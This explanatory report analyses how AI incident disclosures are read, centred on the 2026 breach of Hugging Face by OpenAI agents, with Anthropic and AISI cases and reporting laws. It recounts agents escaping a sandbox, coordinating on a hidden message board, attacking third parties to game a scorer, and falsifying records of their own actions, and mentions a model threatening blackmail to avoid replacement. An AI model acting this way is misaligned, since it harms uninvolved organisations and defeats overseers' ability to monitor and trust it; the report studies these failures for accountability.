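# Designing AI safety incident disclosures that the public will read correctly

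## What is an AI incident disclosure, and what counts as reading it correctly?

An AI incident disclosure is a public statement that an AI system has caused harm or acted outside the limits its developer set. It usually comes from the company that built the system, and sometimes from an organisation that was testing it. Three appeared within about two weeks in the summer of 2026. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 30 July, Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), about its Claude models. On 4 August, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its *Incident Report* (2026), which described AI agents (models that work through a long task on their own) that had targeted real people and organisations during a test.

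Readers drew very different conclusions from these statements. Some disagreements were about politics or values, but many were about facts, which a reader can get right or wrong.

### Incidents, near misses and the messages about them

There is no generally accepted definition of an AI incident. Several databases and proposals have borrowed wording from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation whose definition requires actual harm. As reproduced in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), the definition covers harm that an AI system causes, directly or indirectly, to people's health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm is classed as a "hazard". The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, also counts "near harm" as an incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield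 and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions in circulation and finds that they divide over whether to include harm that nearly happened. Statutes mostly define their own, narrower categories.

The OECD's definition is too narrow for judging disclosures, since developers also publish accounts of events that did little or no damage. A more useful definition of an **incident** is an event in which an AI system caused harm or acted outside the limits its developer set. In one of Anthropic's cases, for example, Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for the fictional target of a hacking test and got into the company's database, which held several hundred rows of live data.

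A **near miss** is an event that could have caused harm but did not. In the case AISI considered its most serious, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented online identities to press for its approval. A human maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. The event was also an incident, because the agent had gone outside the limits of its test. Since the categories overlap, readers cannot tell from the word "incident" alone whether any harm occurred.

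Other industries study near misses to learn from them. International aviation rules require investigators to examine them without assigning blame, as *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) notes, and banking rules treat them as data for managing risk. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system like these for AI. For the most part, the public hears about an AI near miss only if somebody chooses to publish it.

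A **public disclosure** is a statement about an incident that anyone can read, such as Anthropic's post of 30 July. A **notification** goes directly to an authority or to the people or organisations affected. Anthropic sent notifications to three affected organisations on 27 July and had reached two of them by the time it published its post three days later. Hugging Face notified an authority when it reported the attack on its systems to the police, before it knew whose models were responsible, according to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026). The recipient of a notification can ask questions and receive details that would be dangerous to publish, whereas a public disclosure has to be clear to readers who can't ask questions.

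### Why developers test models with reduced safeguards

Most of the 2026 incidents happened during tests. The testers had switched off some of the model's protections and then told it to attack something, which looks reckless to anyone unfamiliar with such tests.

Developers turn off a model's filters during testing to measure what the model can do without them. A publicly released model has several layers of protection. It is trained to decline certain requests, and separate filters, called classifiers, detect dangerous activity and block it. If a tester asks such a model to break into a computer and a filter stops the attempt, the tester learns something about the filter but very little about whether the model could have succeeded. Developers want to know that before release because filters can fail, and because the answer determines how strong the filters need to be. OpenAI described the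 aim as an estimate of "maximal cyber capabilities". AISI went further and gave its agents access to the open internet, reasoning that a capable human attacker would have it.

Such tests normally run in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be isolated from other systems. Anthropic wrote that testing without safeguards "is safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained". In 2026, the containment failed at OpenAI, was missing by mistake in Anthropic's case, and had a deliberate opening at AISI.

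The testers did not all remove the same safeguards. Anthropic's models lacked the usual classifiers and monitoring but kept their safety training, whereas OpenAI wrote that its models had "reduced cyber refusals". Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, list how the tested system differs from the public one among the questions an outsider most needs answered, since the difference affects how well behaviour in a test indicates behaviour elsewhere.

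This background can also mislead. In a post about other tests, OpenAI (2026) wrote on 4 August that lowered safeguards serve to measure underlying capability, "not how models ordinarily behave in publicly available deployments", and Anthropic wrote that its ordinary safeguards would have blocked what its models did. Both claims are plausible, but they come from companies describing their own products, and neither makes the events less real. In May 2025 Anthropic had reported that its Claude Opus 4 model, in a test, often threatened to expose an engineer's affair to avoid replacement. The engineer, the affair and the company were all fictional, though Goldman (2025), in *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know*, recorded headlines that "blared" about blackmail. "It was only a test" is a fair reply to alarm about that case, but a poor one to alarm about July 2026, when the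 models entered systems belonging to companies with no part in the test.

### Who reads a disclosure, and what they have to decide

When an AI agent enters an organisation's systems, that organisation has the most urgent decisions to make: which passwords to change, which machines to disconnect and whether to warn its customers. It needs times, account names and technical traces, which are better sent in a notification than in a public disclosure. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed the intrusion on its own.

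Authorities must decide whether to step in, whether to warn others and whether the rules need changing. Arnold and Llerena list what authorities would want to know: how the developer detected the breach and how long that took, whether there had been similar events that should have served as a warning, whether any of the harm is still going on, and what safeguards will be in place when testing restarts.

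Investors are concerned more narrowly with whether the event changes the company's value, through lawsuits, lost customers, delayed products or new regulation. They need to know the scale of the event and the costs that may follow.

Specialists (security engineers, AI researchers, rival developers) must decide whether the same thing could be happening in their own systems. They want detailed test conditions and, if possible, the transcripts. There is good evidence that they use such information. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records, and Anthropic found its three incidents. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher whom Goldman quotes, described people like himself as the ones who need information about models, and as "a minority in the world".

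Journalists decide whether there is a story and what goes in the headline, often within hours. They need a short account that remains accurate when read on its own, because most of the public will see only the journalists' version. Members of the public decide whether to keep using a product, whether to take any precaution, and perhaps what to ask of their politicians. AISI wrote a passage for people and businesses, advising them to keep up basic computer security and be careful with code from outside.

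One text can hardly serve all of these people equally well. A researcher cannot check anything using only the paragraph written for journalists, but a worried customer who is given the thirty pages a researcher needs may never reach the line about what to do.

### A working test of correct reading

A person has read a disclosure correctly if, afterwards, their beliefs match the evidence on five points:

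1. what happened;
2. how severe it was;
3. who or what caused it;
4. how often such things happen;
5. what to do about it.

AISI's report is a good example because it contains material on every point. Agents acted against real people and organisations over an internet connection that AISI had given them. They did not break out of their sandbox, and a reader who thinks they did has misunderstood what happened. To understand the severity, a reader needs to know both that AISI identified no resulting real-world harm and that it judged that harm had been only narrowly avoided in several cases, where avoiding it had depended on human vigilance.

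The cause is harder to read correctly. AISI named several contributing factors: the agent's persistence, a faulty task description that in some runs made the intended solution look impossible, open internet access without purpose-built monitoring, and a lack of instructions on how to use that access. However, 41.5% of Americans surveyed for the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) agreed at least somewhat that generative AI systems "can only do what humans tell them to do". Someone who holds that view will probably look for the person who gave the order. In this incident nobody did, although people made mistakes that mattered. AISI also could not yet tell when the agent understood that it was acting on the real world, so a correct reading leaves that question open.

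Frequency depends on the denominator, which is the number of runs, users or cases examined. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8% of runs. But one model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, accounted for nine of those ten runs and took part in only 43, a rate of about 21%. Anthropic found six affected runs among the 141,006 it reviewed, or roughly one in 23,500. The gap between AISI's rate and Anthropic's does not show that Anthropic's tests were thousands of times safer, because AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and Anthropic was searching a large archive of varied tests. Neither figure measures how often incidents happen in ordinary use. The numerator is also uncertain, since Sidhu and colleagues list as an unsolved problem when to count repeated failures as one incident and when to count them as several.

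The evidence on how often incidents happen also changes. After Anthropic's post, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler advised in *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* that two disclosures in nine days "do not establish an industry pattern". By late September, OpenAI and Anthropic were looking into tens of thousands of episodes, according to an Axios report quoted by Parekh (2026) in *AI*, though an episode under review is not yet a confirmed incident. The law firm had read the earlier evidence carefully; it just had less of it. A fair test therefore compares readers' beliefs with the evidence available on the day they read the disclosure.

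The right response to a disclosure depends on the reader. Most people didn't need to take any new precautions because of AISI's report, but people who maintain public software had a reason to check contributions from strangers more carefully.

A reader can pass the test and still disagree with the developer or feel alarmed. Anthropic attributed its three cases more to the test set-up, and to how people ran it, than to the model's aims. A reader can know the same facts and dispute that judgment. Two readers can also agree on all five points and still want opposite laws.

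### Misreading in both directions

A misreading is a conclusion that the evidence does not support, whether too alarmed or too dismissive, and the same words can produce both. Suppose that Corvane, an invented developer, posts this notice:

> During a security evaluation, our most capable model showed unprecedented autonomy and reached systems outside its test environment. We stopped the test at once. We have no evidence of lasting harm, and we are using what we learned to make our products even safer.

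An alarmed reader concludes that a machine wanted to escape and did, and takes "no evidence" to mean that nobody knows where it went. A dismissive reader notices "most capable" and "unprecedented", decides that the company is boasting, and assumes that little happened.

Suppose that in 3 of 2,000 runs the model used a network connection that a technician had left open, and that in one of those runs it copied a small retailer's customer list. Corvane deleted the copy and told the retailer four days later. The alarmed reader is right that something happened but badly wrong about its scale, while the dismissive reader has missed a privacy breach. Neither knows that a technician left the connection open, or that the retailer's customers should watch for fraudulent messages. Corvane's notice contains no false statement of fact, but it omits nearly everything the five points call for, so each reader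 has filled the gaps with what they already thought about AI companies.

Both kinds of reader exist. After OpenAI's statement about Hugging Face, Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* collected replies from people who thought the attack was a marketing stunt, and Newport's *Did OpenAI's New Model Go Rogue?* collected lines from the press about nightmares and the *Terminator* films.

### Credible and believed

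Nobody can apply the test without knowing the evidence. At first the developer holds most of it, so readers must decide how far to trust the developer's account.

A disclosure is **believed** if its audience accepts it, and **credible** if it deserves belief because a false statement would be hard to make or likely to be caught. Credibility depends on who could contradict the statement. When Anthropic wrote that it had contacted three organisations on a given date, at least the two that had answered could have contradicted it. Anthropic also wrote that it was in talks with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, about a review with access to all transcripts. That review would add a good deal of credibility once it happened, but on 30 July it was still only a plan.

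Readers may disbelieve a credible statement. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) cites a 2025 Pew Research Center survey in which 59% of the US public had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly. People with so little confidence may dismiss accurate notices along with misleading ones. Readers may also believe a statement that isn't credible. In *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, the philosopher O'Neill gives the example of savers who trusted the fraudster Bernard Madoff with their money. *When Visibility Outpaces Verification* (2026) suggests that readers of online discussions about AI agents may judge a post's reliability by the attention it receives.

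O'Neill concludes that "intelligently placed and intelligently refused trust is the proper aim", rather than more trust. The Gresham College lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?* adds that polls record attitudes, which may not match the evidence, so a poll cannot establish whether anyone deserves trust. A developer whose notice scores well with readers has learned only that it was persuasive. Proponents of outside checking aim instead for what *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls "justified confidence", which they want to make available even to people who strongly distrust the companies.

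Outside checking would not have helped the alarmed reader of Corvane's notice much, because that reader doubted only one phrase. An auditor could have confirmed every sentence without correcting the impression that a machine was on the loose. To correct it, the notice needed to mention the number of runs, the open connection and the retailer's customer list.

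## What did OpenAI say about the Hugging Face breach, and how was it read?

Hugging Face, OpenAI and a team of outside investigators all published accounts of the breach, so readers can compare the early statements with later ones. Between 16 July and 26 August 2026, the published accounts changed on most of the disputed points. Some of the fiercest arguments took place before OpenAI had published the relevant facts, including a series of warning signs that went back to May.

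### The July statements

Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before it knew who had attacked it. The disclosure described an intrusion "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system", with more than 17,000 recorded events. Hugging Face had detected the attack with its own system, which uses language models to sort security alerts. The intruder had reached some internal datasets and several credentials (passwords and access keys), and the company was still checking whether customers and partners were affected. The company gave no motive and said it did not know which model the agents used. It advised users to replace their access keys as a precaution.

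Five days later OpenAI disclosed that a combination of its models had carried out the attack during a test of hacking ability. They included GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, and "an even more capable pre-release model". The test, ExploitGym, asks a model to exploit flaws in pieces of software. According to OpenAI, the models used previously unknown flaws in other software to get out of their sandbox, then broke into Hugging Face to cheat on the test, seeking "to obtain test solutions directly from Hugging Face's production database".

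The statement did not give the dates of the attack or the number of agents, or mention any earlier warnings. OpenAI credited both companies with detection, writing that Hugging Face had "detected and stopped the activity" on its own systems and that "OpenAI's security team discovered this anomalous activity internally". OpenAI explained in August that it had not caught its models during the attack, but most readers of the original statement would have concluded that it had, because the second quotation came straight after a description of the attack on Hugging Face.

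Specialists noticed the gaps within days. Forlini (2026), in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, reported that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, wanted "far more details". John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, requested a transcript and asked whether the agent in charge had known about the hacking. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, posted thirteen points that needed explaining. OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date.

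Hugging Face moved faster and published a technical timeline on 27 July. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) describes a 23-page document with the first exact dates (9 to 13 July) and a count of about 17,600 actions, most of which had failed. The timeline also needed corrections. Two days after publication, Hugging Face clarified that the agents had taken over an unsecured application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, and had not hacked Modal itself. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach) notes that Hugging Face also corrected its wording on the length of the attack, which had lasted about four and a half days, including two and a half inside its systems.

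On 28 July, OpenAI added seven bullet points to its original post. The only substantial news in them was that the agents had also used accounts on four other online services, and a few more during other tests. OpenAI also redescribed the "pre-release model", a phrase that had suggested a product about to launch, as a research prototype it had never meant to release. On 29 July it added that the security company CrowdStrike was checking its findings, and that METR and Redwood Research would assess the models' behaviour. It did not change the sentence about test solutions.

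### The August accounts

On 5 August two OpenAI employees gave a talk at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) uses the video of the talk to set out a timeline that starts in May, two months before the attack. Agents stuck on impossible tasks had begun leaving notes for one another in software they shared, which became a message board. On 26 May some of them got onto the internet without permission, and on 4 July their activity caused an outage. OpenAI deleted the messages, repaired the flaw and believed it had solved the problem, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), but the agents had a new message board within days.

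The speakers also explained how OpenAI had learned it was responsible. It had first contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI's staff to agents breaking into the company's systems. The next day they asked Hugging Face to cancel stolen credentials they had found, and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them because the attacker had used them. Forlini (2026), in *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis*, reported that the video spread quickly and that many viewers found the details more unsettling than they had expected.

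Three documents followed on 26 August. In its technical report, OpenAI added that a monitoring tool had raised an alarm on 27 June. Staff had traced the activity to an ExploitGym test and to the message board, and had advised that the test did not need to be stopped. OpenAI also confirmed that the alert of 19 July concerned activity that played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. Its July sentence about its security team was therefore true of the alert, but gave a false impression of who had caught the attack.

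A companion post, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), summarised the report for a wider audience. The report says early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the post says they "should have". In the press, both Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, quoted the milder "could have".

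The third document, from METR and Redwood, was *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The investigators examined what the agents did and why, but the terms of their investigation excluded OpenAI's own conduct. They counted about 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which had joined the attack.

The table compares the accounts. Bold type marks what was new or different at each stage.

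| Account | Agents' motive | Scale | Who detected it | Other third parties | Earlier warning signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, 16 July | None given | Over 17,000 events; some internal datasets and credentials | Hugging Face | Still checking customers and partners | None mentioned |
| OpenAI, 21 July | **To get test solutions** | **A combination of OpenAI models**; no number of agents | Hugging Face, **and OpenAI "internally"** | None mentioned | None mentioned |
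| Hugging Face's timeline, 27 July | To get test solutions | **About 17,600 actions, 9–13 July** | Hugging Face, which cut off access on 13 July | **A customer of Modal** | Record begins on 9 July |
| OpenAI's updates, 28–29 July | No change | **"Pre-release" model now a research prototype** | No change | **Four accounts on four services; a few more in other tests** | None mentioned |
| OpenAI's talk, 5 August | **Agents stuck on impossible tasks had sought one another's help** | **Agents worked together and also attacked OpenAI** | **OpenAI learned of its role on 20 July, through Hugging Face** | A Modal customer; an account at an unnamed organisation | **Message board and internet access in May; outage on 4 July** |
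| OpenAI's report and post, 26 August | To get test solutions; **the post adds that most agents already had the answer** | **Commands run on 41 Hugging Face servers; four private code repositories copied** | **OpenAI's alert of 19 July concerned separate activity** | A Modal customer; an account at an unnamed organisation | **Staff saw signs in late May; alarm on 27 June did not stop the test** |
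| Wijk and colleagues, 26 August | **Mainly to learn how the scoring worked** | **About 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 in the attack** | Out of scope | Mostly out of scope | Mostly out of scope |

### What the agents wanted

To pass an ExploitGym task, an agent must retrieve a "flag", a piece of hidden data that proves it has broken into the target. Some tasks were impossible because the flaw the agent was supposed to use could not give it a way in. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that came up on the message board.

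Within about four hours, according to Greenblatt (2026), the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it, so they no longer needed to steal answers. But they had read the published description of the test and believed that the scorer, the program that marks the results, would also check how they had obtained the flag. Most of their later effort went into fooling that check, which OpenAI's version of the test did not include. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly because they hoped to find out there how the scorer worked.

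The difference affects how severe the incident seems to a reader. Stealing an answer sheet is a familiar kind of cheating. These agents already had the answers, and besides targeting the scoring, they experimented with falsifying the records of their own actions, which people rely on to find out what an agent did. The investigators found falsified entries, all of them small trials, in about 7% of the transcripts they examined. Where the agents gave a reason for tampering, it was always to deceive the automated scorer, never people. Forlini called the attack an "elaborate cover up", which is defensible, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the agents were hiding from OpenAI's staff.

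The investigators stated their conclusion tentatively, writing only that the attack "seemed" to have this motive. They had only six days on OpenAI's premises and relied heavily on AI tools that they described as often unreliable. Some evidence also supports OpenAI's original account. On 9 July, for example, one agent broke into the application at Modal in case an earlier test there had solved its task. Still, OpenAI's own post supports the investigators on the decisive point. In it, OpenAI reported that most agents already had the correct flag, and that many kept attacking Hugging Face because of what they believed about the scorer.

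OpenAI did not present this as a correction. In its technical report, published the same day, it still wrote that the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". A journalist who read only the report would have repeated the July version in good faith.

### The marketing stunt

People who called the breach a marketing stunt meant different things. Some doubted that anything serious had happened. Platformer reported that when the journalist Casey Newton posted about the notes OpenAI's agents had left, a Bluesky user replied that this was "basically a marketing pitch for their models". Others accepted that the break-in was real but objected to how OpenAI had announced it. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins described the statement as "very obviously a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". Heather Ceylan, the head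 of information security at the software company Box, wrote that "the PR spin is a little too clean" and that both companies came out looking great.

OpenAI's wording on 21 July made it easy for readers who already distrusted the company to see the disclosure as an advertisement. The headline said that OpenAI and Hugging Face "partner to address security incident", although the breach came from OpenAI's side and Hugging Face was the victim. The text called the incident "unprecedented" and credited the models with "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities". It included a chart of how well recent models perform at hacking, encouraged other organisations to apply for access to OpenAI's security models, and closed with a warm quotation from Hugging Face's chief executive. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) repeated that praise the same day. The disclosure gave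 no dates or numbers to counter the promotional impression.

There is strong evidence that the incident was neither invented nor trivial. Hugging Face had announced the attack and reported it to the police before it knew that OpenAI was involved. The investigators later read the agents' transcripts. The breach also set back OpenAI, which paused some of its training and put its largest planned run on hold.

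Newton, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, called the stunt theory "ridiculous" for similar reasons. He took more seriously the suggestion that OpenAI might gain from presenting a security failure as proof of its models' power, though he doubted the gain could outweigh the damage. That suggestion holds up well as a criticism of the announcement, which mixed an admission with a sales pitch, whatever OpenAI intended.

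### The rogue AI

Headlines mostly presented the breach as an AI escaping human control. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) attributed the word "rogue" to OpenAI, although it appears nowhere in the statement of 21 July. ABC7 wrote in its headline that the technology had acted "on its own". A reader commented under Hugging Face's first notice that this was "literally the plot of terminator 2".

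Neither company used the word "rogue", but their language suggested it. Hugging Face's notice stressed that the attack was autonomous from end to end. OpenAI described its models as "hyperfocused" and "going to extreme lengths", and its account of the attack attributed nearly every action to them and hardly mentioned the people running the test. Hugging Face's timeline, as quoted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, opened with "an autonomous AI agent", in the singular. This helped establish the idea of one determined machine. After the August reports, the security site Breached.company (2026) told its readers that its July story had been wrong on this point. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) made the opposite mistake, putting "thousands" of agents on the message board when the investigators had counted about 1,200.

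Much of the evidence supports the alarmed reading. Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, and that over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board at the time quickly joined in anyway. This also refutes a reassuring heading in Forlini's July article, "the AI didn't know it was hacking". She had based it partly on a remark by Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who noticed that the agent only simulated the result whenever it issued a destructive command to the company's cloud systems.

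Carreira's observation still counts against the *Terminator* version, as does the agents' aim, which was to pass a test. OpenAI had told them to hack something, had removed some of their safeguards and had unintentionally given many of them impossible tasks. A few agents refused to take part, and one reasoned that the others' access was "clearly unethical". "Rogue" is accurate if it means that the agents went beyond their instructions, but the published evidence does not show that they were hostile to people or wanted to be free of them.

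Some people rejected the rogue story so firmly that they made a different error. "The only intent comes from the prompt that starts the action", another Bluesky user told Newton. Even if machines have no intent, the prompt cannot explain the choice of victim, because at least one agent noted in its reasoning that the task named a different target, and the attack went ahead. OpenAI's technical report left out the exact prompt, as Forlini pointed out, which makes this harder to check.

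### The security failure

A third group focused on what OpenAI had done. Hutchins told Straight Arrow that the company was "completely reckless" because it had lowered the models' guardrails, run them in a poorly isolated environment and failed to watch them closely enough to stop them. Johannes Klingebiel, a researcher at a German media laboratory, read the announcement as an attempt to shift the blame. He paraphrased it as "it went rogue, so it's not us to blame, it's the model".

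In July these critics were partly guessing. OpenAI had described its test environment as "highly isolated" and concluded that safety "must keep pace" with the models' abilities, which made the breach sound like a consequence of progress. It did say it was improving containment and monitoring. But nothing in the statement showed that staff had seen trouble coming, so a reader could reasonably have concluded that the attack came without warning.

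The August documents largely supported the critics. In late May, staff had noticed agents using the message board and the internet. The alarm on 27 June did not stop the test. After the outage on 4 July, the people leading the response did not understand the significance of the message board, and the tests resumed on 7 July, a day before the agents got out again. OpenAI already had a system for monitoring its models' reasoning but had not used it on these tests. OpenAI estimated that the system's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face's systems. It also found that training had sometimes rewarded a model for getting around its restrictions.

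According to the report, agents in a separate training exercise had also used leaked Hugging Face credentials on 26 May to create material on the company's site. OpenAI found no evidence of a connection with the July attack. Even so, a reader of the first statement would have been surprised to learn that OpenAI's agents had misused Hugging Face accounts before July.

Hundreds of agents that were supposed to work separately divided the work among themselves and together found previously unknown flaws, so calling the breach an *ordinary* security failure goes too far. Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, wrote in October that later research had revealed agents that "were not properly restricted", rather than agents that were cheating or hacking. Higgins is right that the agents were not properly restricted, but the investigators' report largely describes cheating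 and hacking.

Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) make a more careful case in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*. By November, a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general were looking into the incident. Nguyen and colleagues warn that if these inquiries focus on how the models behaved and neglect the test environment and management's decisions, they "risk building the company's defense for it". The researchers object even to "misaligned", the field's usual term for a model that pursues something its developers did not intend.

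The warning is sensible, because a sentence with a model as its subject easily leaves out the person who decided to keep the test running. The objection to the term is weaker, because OpenAI calls the agents misaligned in its August post and also admits that it handled the early signs badly. A company can therefore use the word without hiding its own mistakes. Newton made much the same point in July, when he wrote that a lab can be responsible for its models without fully controlling them.

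### How many people held each view

The people quoted above are journalists, security professionals and social media users, and nobody knows how well they represent the public. No published poll appears to have tested what people understood about the breach. Polls taken afterwards measured general attitudes to AI. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* found that half of Americans were worried about AI in August 2026, and that the share who were angry about it had risen to 30%, from 19% in late 2024. Much else happened in those two years, so the rise cannot be attributed to the Hugging Face breach.

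The closest thing to direct evidence is Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). Engagious held focus groups in July and August to find persuasive arguments for AI safety rules, and in the August sessions it told participants the story of the breach. Most had never heard of it, four weeks after the first notice, so they had not misread OpenAI's statement. Many were horrified. Participants brought up *The Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Star Trek*, but the script had mentioned science fiction and Hollywood, which probably prompted these references. They were also reacting to Engagious' version of the story, in which a model escaped its sandbox, hacked others and practised deception.

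## What must AI developers report, to whom and how fast?

OpenAI told the public about the Hugging Face breach although it had no clear legal duty to. The United States has no general law requiring AI developers to disclose dangerous behaviour by their models. A developer that discovers such behaviour in testing may not have to report it unless it also exposes personal data, affects investors, harms consumers or falls under industry-specific rules (Merken and Scarcella, 2026, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*).

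California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI, meaning the most powerful general-purpose models. The European Union has its own reporting rules, and US federal agencies added voluntary guidance in October 2026. Most of these rules cover reports to authorities, and very little of what developers report will reach the public.

### The state laws

California's law, in force since January 2026, came first. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, a **critical safety incident** is any of four events:

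1. someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), or alters or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
2. a "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm;
3. loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury;
4. a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

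The threshold for a catastrophic risk is high. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

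New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident the same way California's law does, according to Arnold and Llerena, who analysed the three laws for the legal research institute LawAI. Any gap in California's definition therefore also exists in the other two.

California requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. New York will allow 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Its law and Illinois's both take effect at the start of 2027.

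California's reporting duty applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, whatever their revenue. The $500 million revenue threshold often cited in the press applies to other duties, such as publishing a safety framework.

A California report must include only four things: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. These cover the first of the five points a reader needs to get right, and perhaps part of the second. A developer can comply without explaining the cause, giving a denominator or mentioning earlier warnings. A California State Assembly committee analysis called the bill's approach "very light-touch" and much narrower than that of SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024.

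SB 53 also bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, or about how they manage that risk, unless the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances. The ban covers even voluntary blog posts. But a developer could mislead readers about a smaller incident, such as the theft of a retailer's customer list, without breaking this rule.

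### Did the Hugging Face breach meet the state threshold?

Nobody was hurt in the breach, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so the first three categories do not apply. The fourth applies only if an incident meets all of its several elements.

**Deception against the developer.** When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, the public facts did not show whether the agents had tried to hide anything. The August investigation found that agents had experimented with falsifying records of their own actions. A lawyer could call this deception against OpenAI, because OpenAI ran the test and the records belonged to it. An opposing lawyer would answer that these were small trials, and that the agents that explained them were trying to fool an automated scorer rather than a person.

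**Subverting controls or monitoring.** The deception must also have served this purpose. The agents left their sandbox by exploiting software flaws, which defeats controls but is not obviously deceptive. The scorer they meant to fool marks results and does not restrain the agents. The falsified records are better evidence for this element, because staff rely on such records to find out what agents have done.

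California's AI law excludes an evaluation only if it is designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning deception that subverts the developer's controls. In July, KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* told readers that the law "expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running". Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, and the statute supports them. OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking ability, and the company had not planned for its agents to attack a real business.

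Arnold and Llerena thought materially increased catastrophic risk was the hardest element to satisfy, because an incident with limited financial damage and no injuries is far from mass casualties. But the law requires the incident to *demonstrate* greater risk, which it could do without causing much damage. The agents carried out a cyberattack without human oversight and evaded their developer's control, and the law lists both kinds of conduct in its definition of catastrophic risk. It is still uncertain whether the attack showed that much greater harm was likely.

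Arnold and Llerena concluded that the breach was "arguably" not reportable. The August evidence has since made the case for reporting somewhat stronger, but not conclusive.

State officials were more definite. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. A spokesperson for the office later told the news site that the law is not meant to cover every security breach connected with an AI developer. That is a fair description of the law, but in this incident the developer's own models carried out the attack. Snow also spoke more than two weeks before the investigators published their evidence of falsified records.

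That delay exposes a weakness in the law. OpenAI learned of its role on 20 July, so a 15-day deadline running from that date would have expired on 4 August, before the most relevant evidence about deception became public on 26 August. A developer may amend a report, but it will not file one unless it first decides that the incident qualifies. Arnold and Llerena object that this is backwards, because the state needs a report to learn whether a model was deceptive or dangerous, but the developer owes one only if it was.

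The uncertainty also makes the law hard to enforce. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". If the state receives no reports, it cannot easily tell whether no qualifying incidents occurred or developers read the definition in their own favour.

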